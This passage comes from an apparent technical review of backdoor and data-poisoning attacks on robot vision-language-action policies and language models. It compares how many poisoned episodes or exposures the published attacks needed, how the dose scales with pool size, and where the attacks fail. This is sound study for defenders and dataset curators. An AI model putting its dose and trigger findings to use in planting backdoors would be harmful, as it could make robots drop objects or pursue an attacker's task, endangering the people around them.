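The attacker in this study can also tamper only with the training data. The team added one poisoned episode per task to the four LIBERO suites, which came to ten per suite and a little under 2% of the data. They tested two models, the 0.5-billion-parameter VLA-Adapter and π0, a larger policy built for real-time control. Averaged over the suites, the attack success rate was 93.2% on VLA-Adapter and 92.7% on π0, and each model's clean success rate stayed within 1.3 percentage points of the unpoisoned version's.

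At half that rate, 1%, some tasks had no poisoned episode at all, and the success rate dropped sharply. Adding more than one poisoned episode per task helped little. In *DropVLA*'s gripper attack, by contrast, one or two poisoned episodes were enough for ten tasks. A backdoor that alters the approach to a particular object may need an example for each task, whereas one that issues the same command everywhere does not. If that is right, the number of poisoned episodes needed for a *SilentDrift*-style attack on a whole pool would grow with the number of tasks rather than the number of episodes, and an attacker interested in one task would still need only one. This is a guess, because the experiment varied neither the number of tasks nor the number of clean episodes per task.

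The success measure also flatters the attack. *SilentDrift* defines it as the share of the poisoned policy's clean success that disappears when the trigger is present:

attack success rate = (C − T) / C

Here C is the success rate without the trigger and T the rate with it. Unlike the formula in *BadVLA*, this one does not correct for how much the trigger lowers an unpoisoned policy's success rate. It would give an attack success rate of 44% for Bühler and Schutera's unpoisoned model, whose success rate fell from 50% to 27.8% with the trigger. A small mark in the image probably disrupts a policy less than an odd word in the instruction, and the attack success rates here are far above 44%. But the main results don't include an unpoisoned policy tested with the same mark, so part of the 93% may not be due to the poison.

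*When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (Syeda and Elmahallawy, 2026) independently reproduced four published attacks at the same 2% rate, using SmolVLA and two sets of recordings from a low-cost robot arm. *SilentDrift* had a 0% attack success rate on both datasets. TabVLA, the earlier version of *DropVLA*, succeeded 38% and 73% of the time, but it also went off when no trigger was present. Its clean accuracy, which drops when ordinary inputs set off the backdoor, was 86% on one dataset and 56% on the other. Syeda and Elmahallawy conclude that neither attack took hold reliably at that rate.

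Their test does not refute the original results. They used a different model, recordings and tasks, and they scored on 100 held-out frames per dataset instead of robot rollouts. Single predictions may not reveal a drift that makes an arm miss after many steps. The reproduction does undermine the idea that a 2% dose works on any dataset. In the LIBERO experiment, 2% meant one episode for each of ten tasks, and it means something different in a dataset with a single task.

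### Failure from a changed starting posture

Guo and colleagues used the arm's initial posture as the trigger and poisoned a much higher fraction of the data. They had 100 recordings for each of five real tasks, such as opening a drawer or pressing a button, and poisoned ten per task, or 10%. They trained five kinds of policy, from small imitation-learning networks to OpenVLA, and ran 100 trials per task. With the trigger posture, the robots failed in 89.5% to 98.3% of trials. The attacker again tampered only with the training data, apart from having to set the arm's posture at the moment of attack.

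Guo and colleagues also varied the poison rate, using SmolVLA on all five tasks. They report an attack success rate above 90% at 10% poison, and say that higher rates began to disrupt the policy's normal operation. They therefore recommend 10% as the best balance for an attacker, not as the minimum dose.

Their results need some caution for two other reasons. Their attack success rate is the failure rate in triggered trials, with no correction for ordinary failures. Without the trigger, their poisoned ACT policy (one of the small networks) failed at pick-and-place in 21.4% of trials. The main comparison also doesn't test an unpoisoned policy starting from the trigger posture, although a strange starting position could make a clean policy fail too.

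Some of their simulated results make little sense if the attack success rate is simply the share of runs that fail with the trigger present. On LIBERO's suite of long tasks, the poisoned ACT policy succeeded in 48.3% of runs without the trigger and so failed in 51.7%. Its attack success rate is 45.7%, which would mean that the trigger made failure slightly less common. A second small policy shows the same pattern. Either the backdoor had no effect on these two models or the published rate measures something other than plain failure. The results on the physical arm do not have this problem and remain the better evidence.

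The effect of ten poisoned episodes depends on the actions recorded in them. When Guo and colleagues replaced the actions in the poisoned recordings with random movements at the same dose, the attack success rate on SmolVLA fell from about 90% to between 68% and 76%, and success without the trigger dropped by 12 to 23 points. Actions that vary between poisoned recordings give the network no regular pattern to learn, and they spoil its ordinary behaviour. This probably also explains why the data-only baseline in *BadVLA* produced a broken policy.

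Syeda and Elmahallawy reproduced this attack with a 20% poisoning rate, twice the original. It scored 86% on their sorting task and 74% on their pick-and-place task, somewhat below Guo and colleagues' results with SmolVLA at a 10% rate.

### Factory arms and a simulated car

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation*, tested two commercial industrial arms, a FANUC and an xArm, on sorting screws by colour and putting parts into boxes. They modified five episodes, reported as a ratio of 0.1, which implies about fifty in total. The trigger was an ordinary object in the workspace, and it made the robot drop the part while lifting it. Across both arms and tasks, the attack worked in 8 to 10 of 10 rollouts, and the poisoned policies completed the normal task in 8 to 10 of 10.

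Eight successes in ten rollouts are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%. Across all 40 triggered rollouts, the attack worked 36 times, which is strong evidence of a large effect, but the arms are hard to compare with so few rollouts each. The team tested only one dose, five poisoned episodes, so the attack may need fewer. After they fine-tuned on clean data to try to remove the backdoor, the attack still worked in three or four of five trials on the sorting task.

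In *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025) studied a simulated racing car with five possible actions, such as accelerating or turning left. Their attacker adds a visual mark to some of the frames in which the demonstrator was accelerating, so that the policy learns to associate the mark with accelerating. The recorded actions stay unchanged, so a reviewer could notice the mark but no bad driving.

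When 5% of the accelerating frames carried the mark, or 2.31% of all frames, the mark made the policy accelerate nearly 100% of the time, averaged over five seeds with ten rollouts each. A separate comparison over ten seeds gave 96.5%, against 30.8% for an unpoisoned policy that saw the same mark. The unpoisoned policy accelerates in many frames whatever else is in the image, so the baseline is 30.8% rather than zero. Several of the robot-arm studies lack this control. Less conspicuous triggers reached near-perfect control only when 20 to 25% of the accelerating frames carried them, four to five times the share needed with the mark.

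These doses do not convert directly into numbers of episodes, because the attacker can edit frames anywhere in the dataset, while a contributor to a shared pool can only add their own recordings. If accelerating frames are spread evenly over the episodes, marking all of them in one episode out of twenty gives the same total of 2.31%. Kalra and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would be as strong with the poison concentrated in a few episodes.

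They did show that controlling one action does not guarantee control over the outcome. When they triggered the backdoor at 100 random moments in a race, the car's average score fell only from 833 to 795. When they chose moments at which the policy strongly favored a different action, the score fell to about −4,700. Accelerating does no harm on a straight road, so success rates for a single forced action don't establish how dangerous the action is. *DropVLA* deliberately activated the trigger at the worst moment, when the robot was already holding something.

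### When the attacker controls training

The attack in *BadVLA* also has near-perfect scores, but it has no meaningful poison count because none of its demonstrations shows a malicious movement. The attacker first adjusts the part of the model that processes images so that its output stays close to the original for ordinary images but moves far from it for triggered ones. The attacker then freezes that part and fine-tunes the rest on clean demonstrations alone. The robot fails because the trigger produces internal signals that the rest of the network was never trained on.

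The attack's average score with OpenVLA on the four LIBERO suites was between 96.1% and 98.3% for each of three visual triggers. Other teams measured lower scores, with Guo and colleagues getting 54% to 76% on a physical arm, and Syeda and Elmahallawy getting 38% on one of their datasets and 82% on the other. Syeda and Elmahallawy report a 20% poison rate for their version, but the original two-stage design has no clear equivalent. A curator can't use any of these results to work out how many contributed recordings are dangerous.

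### One size of dataset per experiment

None of the data-only attack studies in this group varied the size of the clean training set while holding the attack fixed. *DropVLA* used one set of 432 episodes, Bühler and Schutera used one of 320, and Guo and colleagues used 100 recordings for every task. Their dose sweeps therefore have the same limit as the one by Huang and colleagues, in which the number and fraction of poisoned demonstrations rose together.

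Comparing the studies does not fill the gap. The sets range from about fifty episodes to about five hundred, and the doses that worked range from one episode to about 22, with no clear sign that larger sets need more. This does not establish that the required count is constant, because the largest set is only ten times the size of the smallest, and the studies differ in robot, model, trigger, attacker's effect and length of training, any of which could change the required count by more than a factor of ten. Most of the doses are also just amounts that the experimenters chose and found sufficient. Only the tests of *DropVLA*'s word trigger, Bühler and Schutera's single episode and the 1% setting in *SilentDrift* show a dose that was too small for its purpose.

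Contributed pools are far larger than these sets, so it matters whether an attack needs a fixed fraction of poisoned episodes or a fixed number. *DropVLA*'s visual trigger worked with about one poisoned episode in 432. In a pool of a million episodes, an attacker would need about 2,300 poisoned episodes if the required fraction stayed the same, but only one if the required number did.

The table lists the data-only results. A dagger marks a number calculated from the study's own figures, and a dash marks a missing figure. The last column gives the result with the trigger present, in each study's own measure.

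| Study and trigger | Episodes in the set | Poison fraction | Poisoned episodes | Trials | Result with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, *DropVLA*, visual | 432 in all | 5% | 22† | 3 seeds × 200 | gripper opens in 99.7% |
| Same, visual | 432 in all | 1.25% | 5† | 3 seeds × 200 | gripper opens in 99.8% |
| Same, visual | 432 in all | 0.31% | 1† (2 if rounded up) | 3 seeds × 200 | gripper opens in 98.7% |
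| Same, word | 432 in all | 5% | 22† | 3 seeds × 200 | gripper opens in 100% |
| Same, word | 432 in all | 1.25% | 5† | 3 seeds × 200 | 66.7%; one seed of three fails† |
| Same, word | 432 in all | 0.31% | 1† (2 if rounded up) | 3 seeds × 200 | 31.2%; two seeds of three fail† |
| Same, real arm, object | – | 4% | – | 200 | attack succeeds in 20% |
| Bühler and Schutera, word | 320 clean | 0.31%† | 1 | 1 model, 90 trials | task completed in 6.7% (unpoisoned model: 27.8%) |
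| Same, word | 320 clean | 0.93%† | 3 | 1 model, 90 trials | task completed in 0% |
| Xu and colleagues, *SilentDrift*, visual | about 500† clean per suite | just under 2% | 10† per suite, one per task | – | 92.7% to 93.2% of clean success lost |
| Syeda and Elmahallawy, reproducing *SilentDrift* | – | 2% | – | 100 frames per dataset | 0% on both datasets |
| Guo and colleagues, starting posture | 100 per task | 10% | 10† per task | 100 per task | task fails in 89.5% to 98.3% |
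| Zhang and colleagues, object | 50† in all | 10% | 5 | 10 per arm and task | attack works in 8 to 10 of 10 |
| Kalra and colleagues, visual, simulated car | – | 2.31% of frames | – | 5 seeds × 10 | car accelerates in about 100% |

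## How many poisoned episodes it takes to redirect a whole task

To complete a task the attacker chose, a robot has to get several steps right in a row. If the instruction mentions a bowl but the attacker wants a cup on the plate, the arm must reach the cup, grip it, lift it, carry it to the plate and set it down so that it stays put. The policy plans each short run of movements from new camera images, so a mistake in one step changes the images it uses for the next. For example, a loose grip may leave the cup tilted, and a handful of poisoned episodes is unlikely to include a tilted cup.

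Small failure rates at each step compound over a whole task. A robot that completes each of five steps 90% of the time finishes the task 59% of the time, and one that completes each step 70% of the time finishes it 17% of the time. A backdoor that opens the gripper needs only one step to succeed, which is probably why one or two poisoned episodes among 432 could plant it.

Unpoisoned robots often fail their instructed tasks, but they almost never complete an attacker's task by accident. Huang and colleagues put the trigger object in front of unpoisoned versions of four VLAs, and none completed the attacker's task on any LIBERO suite. Target success rates therefore don't need to be corrected for ordinary failures.

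### Attacks that only add recordings

Zhou and colleagues built their attack, GoBA, from episodes that people recorded in simulation with a hand controller. In each episode, the arm ignores the instruction, picks up a box with a toxic-material label and puts it on the right side of the table. The main experiments used a nominal poison rate of 10%. Under the team's allocation rule, that meant five poisoned episodes for each of the ten tasks in a suite, or 50 alongside 500 clean ones.

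At that dose, π0 completed the attacker's task in 97.0% of triggered runs, averaged over the four suites, and OpenVLA in 58.4%. Neither model lost more than 0.3 percentage points of clean success. The models differ mainly in whether they finish the task. OpenVLA had mostly learned which object to go for, but in 33% to 41% of its runs, depending on the suite, the gripper touched the box and the robot never completed the task. This happened in 2% to 5% of π0's runs.

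Zhou and colleagues also tried lower rates. With 50, 10 and 5 poisoned episodes (nominally 10%, 2% and 1%), the robot completed the attacker's task in 84.9%, 66.5% and 22.9% of runs, respectively. The 84.9% differs from all their main results at the same rate, so these three figures are best compared only with each other.

At the lowest dose, five of the ten tasks contained one poisoned episode each, and only those five responded to the trigger. If the other five contributed nothing, the robot completed the attacker's task in about 46% of runs on the affected tasks. At the middle dose, all ten tasks had one poisoned episode each, and the robot completed the attacker's task in 66.5% of runs on average. The improvement probably came from the poisoned episodes of other tasks, which showed the same box going to the same place. Any such carryover was not enough to hijack a task with no poisoned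 episode of its own.

The results also depend on which object the robot has to pick up. When the trigger object was a knife, which the human operators had found the hardest to grasp, OpenVLA touched it without finishing in 59.0% of runs and finished in only 25.6%, at the same 10% poison rate. Even changing the packaging of a box of cookies raised completion from 62.3% to 77.3%.

*AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that runs many published attacks under common conditions, includes its own attack, BackdoorVLA. The trigger is a word in the instruction together with an object in the scene. The attacker's task in each case was a movement sequence drawn at random from the same LIBERO suite. The policy may therefore have already learned the movements from clean episodes, in which case the poison would only have had to teach it when to switch, which is easier than teaching it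 to handle a new object.

Averaged over the suites, OpenVLA's target success rate was 61.1% at a 2% poison rate (about 10 poisoned episodes per suite), 75.4% at 4% (about 20) and 75.7% at 10% (about 50). Success on a single suite could vary widely as the dose rose. π0-fast, a version of π0 that predicts actions as tokens, went from 44.4% to 82.2% and back to 41.1% on the spatial suite. Li and colleagues also give two different averages for π0-fast at 4%, 48.2% in their main comparison and 43.2% in the dose comparison. These differences look like chance variation between training or test runs, which the published figures do not measure, so the results are too noisy to locate a minimum dose.

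OpenVLA's results on the suite of long tasks are an exception, climbing steadily from 7.8% to 19.2% to 49.4%. Li and colleagues think these tasks are too varied for a few poisoned episodes to cover them. Long tasks also give errors more time to build up, which would have the same effect.

A contributor to a public pool might do worse than these figures. Li and colleagues found that target success rose with training and then declined, which they attributed to the policy relying more on clean data over time. They chose how long to train each model partly to help the attack, but a contributor cannot decide when the victim stops training. On a physical Franka arm at a 4% poisoning rate, their attack completed the attacker's task in 50% of trials, averaged over two policies with different targets, and the policies completed ordinary tasks 60% of the time.

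### Where low-dose attacks break down

Huang and colleagues tested both attacks at a lower dose than Li and colleagues had used. In LIBERO's spatial suite, they replaced five of the 500 clean episodes with poisoned ones, each from a different task. They also used five poisoned episodes in each of the other suites. They then trained four VLAs on each suite and ran every policy 500 times with the trigger present. The earlier attacks, BackdoorVLA and GoBA, averaged target success rates of 15.5% and 13.0%, and neither exceeded 35.6% for any pairing of model and suite. The new method averaged 78.2%, with a low of 64.0%.

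The table lists the target success rates of attacks that used ordinary training on mixed data. The counts in the headings are approximate for BackdoorVLA, and a dash means that no result was reported for that case at that dose.

| Attack, model and who tested it | 1% (5 episodes) | 2% (10) | 4% (20) | 10% (50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoBA, dose comparison, Zhou and colleagues | 22.9% | 66.5% | – | 84.9% |
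| GoBA, OpenVLA, Zhou and colleagues | – | – | – | 58.4% |
| GoBA, π0, Zhou and colleagues | – | – | – | 97.0% |
| BackdoorVLA, OpenVLA, Li and colleagues | – | 61.1% | 75.4% | 75.7% |
| BackdoorVLA, SpatialVLA, Li and colleagues | – | 51.1% | 51.6% | 62.7% |
| BackdoorVLA, π0-fast, Li and colleagues | – | 28.1% | 43.2% | 41.4% |
| GoBA, OpenVLA, Huang and colleagues | 7.7% | – | – | – |
| BackdoorVLA, OpenVLA, Huang and colleagues | 10.6% | – | – | – |

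The two teams that tested BackdoorVLA on OpenVLA set different target tasks and judged success differently, so the jump from 10.6% to 61.1% is not reliable evidence of a threshold between five and ten episodes. On the spatial suite, Huang and colleagues counted a success only if the object rested within about five centimetres of the plate's centre, nearly still and free of the gripper, for twelve consecutive steps.

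Their measurements on the spatial suite follow each triggered run through approach, grasp, lift, release and stable placement, and they show where the weaker attacks fail. The arm reached the trigger object in almost every run under every attack. With OpenVLA-OFT, a faster successor to OpenVLA that predicts whole action chunks, the share of GoBA runs still on course fell by 49.8 points between lift and release, and 7.6% ended in a stable placement. The robot must therefore have lifted the object in at least 57% of runs. Under BackdoorVLA, it released the object in about 60% of runs and placed it stably in 14.8%. That 60% includes cups the robot dropped, because a release counts wherever the object lands.

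Five poisoned episodes were enough to draw the robot to the wrong object and often to make it pick the object up, but seldom enough to make it finish the target task. The low target success rates understate the danger, because a robot that lifts the wrong object and drops it halfway can still break something or hurt someone.

### Interference from clean episodes

A training sample's gradient is the push it gives the policy's parameters. The cosine of the angle between two gradients measures how much they conflict, from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. Huang and colleagues found that under ordinary shared training, clean and poisoned gradients conflicted in 68% of comparisons, with an average cosine of −0.10. Under their own method, the conflict fell to 38% and the average cosine rose to +0.09.

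*ATAAT* (Chen, Long and colleagues, 2026) also reports strong conflict in OpenVLA and attributes the failure of older attacks to it. On the spatial suite at a 5% poison rate, two attacks that could alter only the data reached target success rates of 4.5% and 13.1%. The poisoned policies in these comparisons completed only 4.5% to 17.5% of ordinary tasks, so the training had largely broken them. Zhou and colleagues used ordinary training on the same model and suite at a 10% poison rate and got 57.9% target success with 86.0% clean success. Conflict evidently does not make every data-only attack fail, and something else may have gone wrong in the *ATAAT* runs.

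A rough calculation shows how conflict could make dilution work. Suppose the average clean gradient has strength *C*, the average poisoned gradient has strength *P*, and the cosine between them is −0.10. With a poison fraction *f* and a small parameter update, the error on poisoned samples falls only if

f · P > 0.10 · (1 − f) · C

The poisoned gradient has to be about ten times as strong as the clean one at *f* = 1%, and about a hundred times as strong at 0.1%. If *P* and *C* stayed the same as the pool grew, a fixed number of poisoned episodes would eventually be too few to redirect the task, and the attacker would need to poison a roughly constant fraction of the pool.

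*C* and *P* change during training. As the policy learns the clean tasks, its errors on them shrink and so does *C*, while *P* stays large until the policy has learned the backdoor. Clean data may therefore delay a backdoor without preventing it, and can even help the policy learn it, as Clarke and colleagues found with language models. The 68% comes from comparing gradients at one moment, which leaves out these changes, so it can't be used to estimate the scaling exponent.

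Further training on clean data also only partly weakened the backdoor. Huang and colleagues trained one poisoned policy for another 5,000 steps on clean episodes alone. Its target success rate fell from 86.4% to 73.4%, and its clean success rate fell from 95.2% to 90.2%.

### How much control over training adds

Huang and colleagues attribute the failure of low-dose attacks to too few examples of the attacker's task and to interference from clean data. These causes have different implications for whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned episodes or on their share of the training data. If there are too few examples, the attacker needs more poisoned episodes regardless of the size of the dataset, but if clean data interferes, the number needed may rise as the dataset grows.

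The method has two parts. One adjusts the trigger object's appearance and placement to suit the model, and the other keeps the clean and poisoned updates largely separate during training. On the spatial suite with OpenVLA-OFT, the two together gave a target success rate of 86.4%. The adjusted trigger with ordinary shared training gave 68.8%, and the unadjusted trigger with separated updates gave 20.4%. With the other part in place, adjusting the trigger therefore added 66 points and separating the updates added about 18. If interference from clean updates had been the main obstacle, separating the updates should have worked well even with the unadjusted trigger, and it did not. The policy seems to have needed a stronger link between the trigger and the few movements it had seen, although this result covers only one model on one suite at one dose.

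The 78.2% average assumes the attacker controls training, so it doesn't estimate how well an attack would work for someone who only contributes recordings. The 15.5% figure is much closer to that person's situation, but the two figures also differ in how the models were trained. For OpenVLA-OFT, the two earlier attacks trained from OpenVLA's original weights for 50,000 steps, while the new method trained for 20,000 steps from a model that had already trained on clean data. That head start may account for part of the gap.

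It is less clear whether someone could approach the 68.8% result by contributing data alone. The training mixed clean and poisoned updates in the ordinary way, so a contributor who knew the victim's model well might conceivably do so. But Huang and colleagues adjusted the trigger to the same model they then poisoned. A contributor to a public pool usually can't know which model people will train on it, and the team did not report whether a trigger adjusted to one model works on another.

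They also tested the full method on a physical six-joint arm, using π0.5, a later version of π0, as the policy. The training data contained 200 clean and two poisoned episodes for each of four tasks. When a blue cup was in the scene, the robot put it on a white plate, as the attacker intended, in 46 of 80 trials (57.5%), and failed its instructed task in 72 of the 80. Without the cup, it completed the instructed task in 48 of 80 trials, compared with 50 of 80 for an unpoisoned policy. The poisoned policy therefore completed the attacker's task with the cup present about as often as it completed the instructed task without it.

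With 80 trials, the true target success rate could be between about 47% and 68%. The rate ranged from 40% to 70% across tasks, but 20 trials per task are too few to show that the tasks differed. One policy learned all four tasks, and every poisoned episode had the same cup and plate as its goal, so the attack may have depended on all eight poisoned episodes among 800 clean ones rather than on two among 200 for each task. The attacker also controlled the training here, so someone who only contributed the same recordings would probably get a lower rate.

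### Doses for different behaviours

The best evidence that harder behaviours need more poisoned episodes comes from experiments that apply different definitions of success at the same dose. In Zhou and colleagues' dose comparison, ten poisoned episodes made the robot fail its instructed task in 99.6% of triggered runs but complete the attacker's task in 66.5%. With 50 episodes, the first figure rose only slightly, to 100%, while the second rose to 84.9%.

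Li and colleagues also compare two backdoors at the same 4% rate on the same three models and four suites. With a word and an object as the trigger, a backdoor that opens the gripper succeeded in 93.5% of runs on average, while BackdoorVLA completed the attacker's task in 58.4%. The gap was widest on the long tasks, where the averages were about 96% and 28%. The two success measures differ, but the pattern fits the idea that a weakly learned behaviour is more likely to fail the more steps it requires.

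The ranking reversed on the physical arm, where the gripper backdoor worked in 20% of trials and BackdoorVLA in 50%, again at a 4% poisoning rate. The gripper backdoor used only an object as its trigger, while BackdoorVLA also used a word in the instruction, which does not depend on the camera's view. In simulation, average target success was also higher with a word alone (66.7%) than with an object alone (46.2%). How reliably the robot detects the trigger can therefore matter more than the complexity of the response.

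Separate studies loosely suggest that redirecting a whole task takes more poisoned episodes than triggering a single action. In datasets of about 400 to 500 episodes, one or two poisoned episodes could make a policy open its gripper, while ordinary training on five to ten produced whole-task success rates between 3% and 92%, depending on the model, suite and team. Fifty gave results from 3% to 98%. A single number for whole-task hijacking would therefore hide most of what determines the outcome. All of these experiments used about the same number of clean episodes, so they show that a harder behaviour can raise the constant *c* in k = c · Nᵃ, but not whether it also changes the scaling exponent *a*.

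Language-model research has not tested this dependence properly either. Souly and colleagues planted three behaviours, but with different models and training stages, so their counts do not isolate the effect of the behaviour. Pallakonda and colleagues needed at least 750 poisoned examples for their credential-leaking backdoor, but did not test a simpler behaviour on the same model for comparison.

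The closest controlled test, in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, varied the trigger's complexity, so it tested whether a model recognises when to act. The robot results are mostly about whether a policy can carry out the action after it recognises the trigger.

Pallakonda and colleagues also found that the poison count determined whether a backdoor formed but had little effect on how often it then activated. Whole-task success on robots looks more gradual, rising from 22.9% to 66.5% to 84.9% as the dose increased in Zhou and colleagues' comparison. Averaging across tasks may explain some of that gradual rise, since half of the tasks did not respond at all at the lowest dose. The rest probably reflects errors in physical control, since a policy can recognise the trigger every time and still fail the task by dropping an object.

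## How often training sees a poisoned episode

Language model pretraining usually uses each document once. A robot episode is cut into a hundred or more overlapping samples, and many training runs draw each sample several times. The poison counts in the last three sections are therefore not in the same unit, and the number of poisoned episodes is hard to interpret without knowing how often training drew from them. How often it does so depends on the length of training and the size of the pool, so it also affects whether an attacker needs a constant number of poisoned episodes or a constant fraction of the pool.

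### Exposures and steps

At each training step the program draws a batch of samples and updates the network once. An exposure is one draw of a poisoned frame together with its action chunk. If a run has S steps and B samples per batch, and each draw has probability q of landing on a poisoned frame, then

expected exposures = S × B × q

When the program draws uniformly from all frames, q is the share of frames that are poisoned. Developers who mix datasets often sample them at unequal rates, which changes q. Under uniform sampling, a thirty-second episode is drawn twice as often as a fifteen-second one because it has twice as many frames.

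Samples in the same batch share one update, so the number of steps that contain poison can be smaller than the number of exposures. A whole batch is clean with probability (1 − q)ᴮ, which gives

expected steps containing poison = S × (1 − (1 − q)ᴮ)

The number of poisoned exposures and the number of training steps that contain poison are almost equal when poison is rare and batches are small. At q = 1%, raising the batch size from 8 to 64 gives eight times as many exposures per step, but the share of steps containing poison rises only from about 8% to 47%. This difference matters if the attack's success depends on the number of successive updates on poisoned data, as Souly and colleagues suspect.

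Poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' pretraining runs averaged 1,680 tokens, and a model that trains on such a document once learns from all its tokens in one or a few updates. Robot training shuffles an episode's frames among those of other episodes, so a policy learns from one poisoned episode over many updates. If Souly and colleagues are right, a single poisoned episode may have as much effect as dozens of poisoned documents.

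### Two robot experiments, counted in exposures

For their gripper attack, Xu and colleagues trained on 432 episodes (52,970 frames) for 15,000 steps, with two samples per batch on each graphics processor (GPU). Each GPU therefore drew 30,000 samples, or about 69 per episode. Only about half the frames in a poisoned episode are poisoned, so each GPU drew about 35 poisoned samples from each such episode. With a single GPU, these fall in about 35 different steps, or one step in every 430.

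Xu and colleagues do not state how many GPUs they used. With one GPU, the run would have made 0.57 of a pass through the data and missed many of the poisoned frames. With eight, it would have made about 4.5 passes, and one poisoned episode would have produced about 280 exposures. The learning rate dropped to a tenth of its starting value after 10,000 steps, so the last third of the exposures changed the network much less.

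By the same arithmetic, the five to 22 poisoned episodes that the word trigger needed to take hold in every run amount to between about 170 and 760 exposures per GPU. Souly and colleagues' backdoors needed between a few dozen and 250 exposures. The robot doses look very low when counted in episodes, but much less so when counted in exposures. The visual trigger still stands out because it worked with one or two episodes, perhaps as few as 35 exposures.

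Bühler and Schutera trained their freezing backdoor for 40,000 steps on 320 clean episodes plus three poisoned ones. All the episodes lasted fifteen seconds, so uniform sampling would give each 1/323 of the draws. They do not report the batch size, but other instructions for fine-tuning the same model, SmolVLA, suggest a range of 8 to 64. The lower figure is the default in a script from RoboVerse, a robot-learning toolkit, and the higher one comes from an example command for LeRobot, the open-source library Bühler and Schutera used.

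A batch size of 8 would give about 990 exposures per poisoned episode, and a batch size of 64 about 7,900. The three episodes together would have between 3,000 and 24,000 exposures, spread over 2,900 to 18,000 of the 40,000 steps. With the larger batch, nearly half of all updates would have included poisoned data, although poisoned episodes made up less than 1% of the dataset.

Training repeats recordings just as heavily in other small-data experiments. Guo and colleagues trained each model for 200,000 steps. If they trained a separate model on each task's 100 recordings, they would draw each recording an average of 2,000 times even with a batch size of one.

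### Fixed passes and fixed steps

Suppose a pool has N episodes of similar length, k of them poisoned, and that a share s of the frames in each poisoned episode carries poison. Then q is s × k/N, and

exposures per poisoned episode = S × B × s / N

How this number changes as the pool grows depends on how the developer sets S. If the developer keeps the number of passes through the data fixed, ten times as many episodes require ten times as many steps, so S/N and the number of exposures per poisoned episode stay the same. If the developer instead keeps the number of steps fixed, perhaps because the computing budget is fixed, exposures per poisoned episode fall as 1/N.

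If a backdoor forms after some fixed number of exposures E, whatever the pool size, the attacker needs

k = E × N / (S × B × s)

With a fixed number of passes, S grows in proportion to N, so the two cancel and the scaling exponent is 0. With a fixed number of steps, k grows in proportion to N and the exponent is 1. If S grows with N but more slowly, as Nᵇ with b between 0 and 1, the exponent is 1 − b. For example, a developer who doubles the steps for every fourfold increase in data gets an exponent of 0.5.

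The table extends Xu and colleagues' setup to larger pools, assuming one GPU and 35 required exposures. Only the first row describes an actual experiment.

| Episodes in the pool | Exposures per poisoned episode at 15,000 steps | Poisoned episodes needed at 15,000 steps | Steps needed to keep 0.57 passes | Poisoned episodes needed at 0.57 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 432 | 35 | 1 | 15,000 | 1 |
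| 4,320 | 3.5 | 10 | 150,000 | 1 |
| 43,200 | 0.35 | 100 | 1.5 million | 1 |
| 432,000 | 0.035 | 1,000 | 15 million | 1 |

In the bottom row, if the pool contained only one poisoned episode, a run of 15,000 steps would probably never draw a frame from it. Such a run would also cover only a small part of the clean data, so a sensible developer would train for longer and would have to choose how much longer.

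Bühler and Schutera project that an attack on the LeRobot community collection of 22,900 episodes would need about 230 poisoned ones, which is close to what the exposure formula gives for fixed steps. With the same steps and batch size, each episode in that collection would receive about 1/71 as many draws as in a set of 323, so matching the exposures of the original three poisoned episodes would take about 213. If the victim instead made as many passes through the large collection as through the small one, the formula gives three.

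### The regime behind the language-model result

Souly and colleagues fine-tuned for one pass through each dataset, so larger datasets took more steps, and each poisoned sample was used once whether it was among 1,000 examples or 100,000. A near-constant number of poisoned samples therefore meant a near-constant number of exposures. Their pretraining runs were also longer on larger datasets.

In the Llama experiments, which used batches of 32, larger datasets spread the poisoned samples over more updates. A hundred poisoned samples among 1,000 examples appear in about 30 of the roughly 31 training steps, while the same hundred among 100,000 examples appear in about 98 steps. If the number of updates containing poison is what matters, this would help the attacker and could offset some of the dilution. It can't fully explain the constant count, though, because the GPT-3.5-turbo experiments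 used a batch size of one, so every poisoned sample had its own update at every dataset size.

Another experiment by Souly and colleagues resembles training for a fixed number of steps. The Pythia runs that varied the poison rate each lasted 300 steps, with 1,024 samples per batch. By the end, the run with the lowest rate had seen about 300 poisoned samples and the run with the highest about 15,000. Souly and colleagues treat this as evidence that an attack needs a constant number of poisoned samples, because success tracked the number seen. But if the victim stops training after 300 steps, the poisoned fraction determines that number. The finding that exposures matter is therefore compatible with the finding that the fraction matters, and which one applies to an attacker depends on when training ends.

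A backdoor might not need the same number of exposures in every pool, because exposures become rarer as the pool grows. In the bottom row of the table, a run with fixed passes would go about 430,000 steps between poisoned frames, and the policy might forget what it learned from one before seeing the next. Souly and colleagues found that a backdoor planted at the start of Llama's fine-tuning faded to almost nothing after about 100,000 clean examples. Yet the GPT-3.5-turbo backdoor formed even in the largest dataset, where poisoned samples were on average more than a thousand clean updates apart, so forgetting evidently did not prevent learning at that spacing. Nobody has tested robot policies at comparable spacings, let alone at hundreds of thousands of steps.

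### Which regime robot policies use

The robot poisoning experiments described above set training length in steps, with 15,000 for Xu and colleagues, 40,000 for Bühler and Schutera, and 200,000 for Guo and colleagues. The published fine-tuning instructions do the same. RoboVerse's script defaults to 100,000 steps, and LeRobot's example uses 20,000, with the advice to adjust the number according to performance and use. A user who keeps the suggested number for every dataset size is training with fixed steps, while one who follows the advice may end up somewhere between the two regimes.

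Training on the whole community collection with LeRobot's example settings would make 1.28 million draws from 10.6 million frames, about an eighth of a pass. It would draw from each episode about 56 times on average, compared with at least 990 times in Bühler and Schutera's run. In this case, adding clean data reduces the influence of a given number of poisoned episodes roughly in proportion.

None of the robot attacks described so far pretrained a policy on a pool of tens of thousands of episodes, so they don't show how a longer training schedule and a larger pool would together affect an attack. A developer can calculate the number of passes over the pool from a model's training record by multiplying steps by batch size and dividing by the number of frames. If successive versions of a policy keep roughly the same number of passes as their pools grow, exposure arithmetic implies that an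 attacker needs a constant number of poisoned episodes. If the number of passes shrinks, the attacker needs more. Telling these cases apart requires records from models trained on pools of different sizes, because the exponent describes how training length changes with pool size.

### Repeats and distinct examples

The exposure count is the same for a thousand draws of one frame as for one draw each of a thousand different frames. Repeating a frame gives the network more chances to fit it, but no new information about what the trigger looks like from another angle or what to do if the cup starts somewhere else. Once the policy closely reproduces a poisoned sample, drawing that sample again probably changes the policy little.

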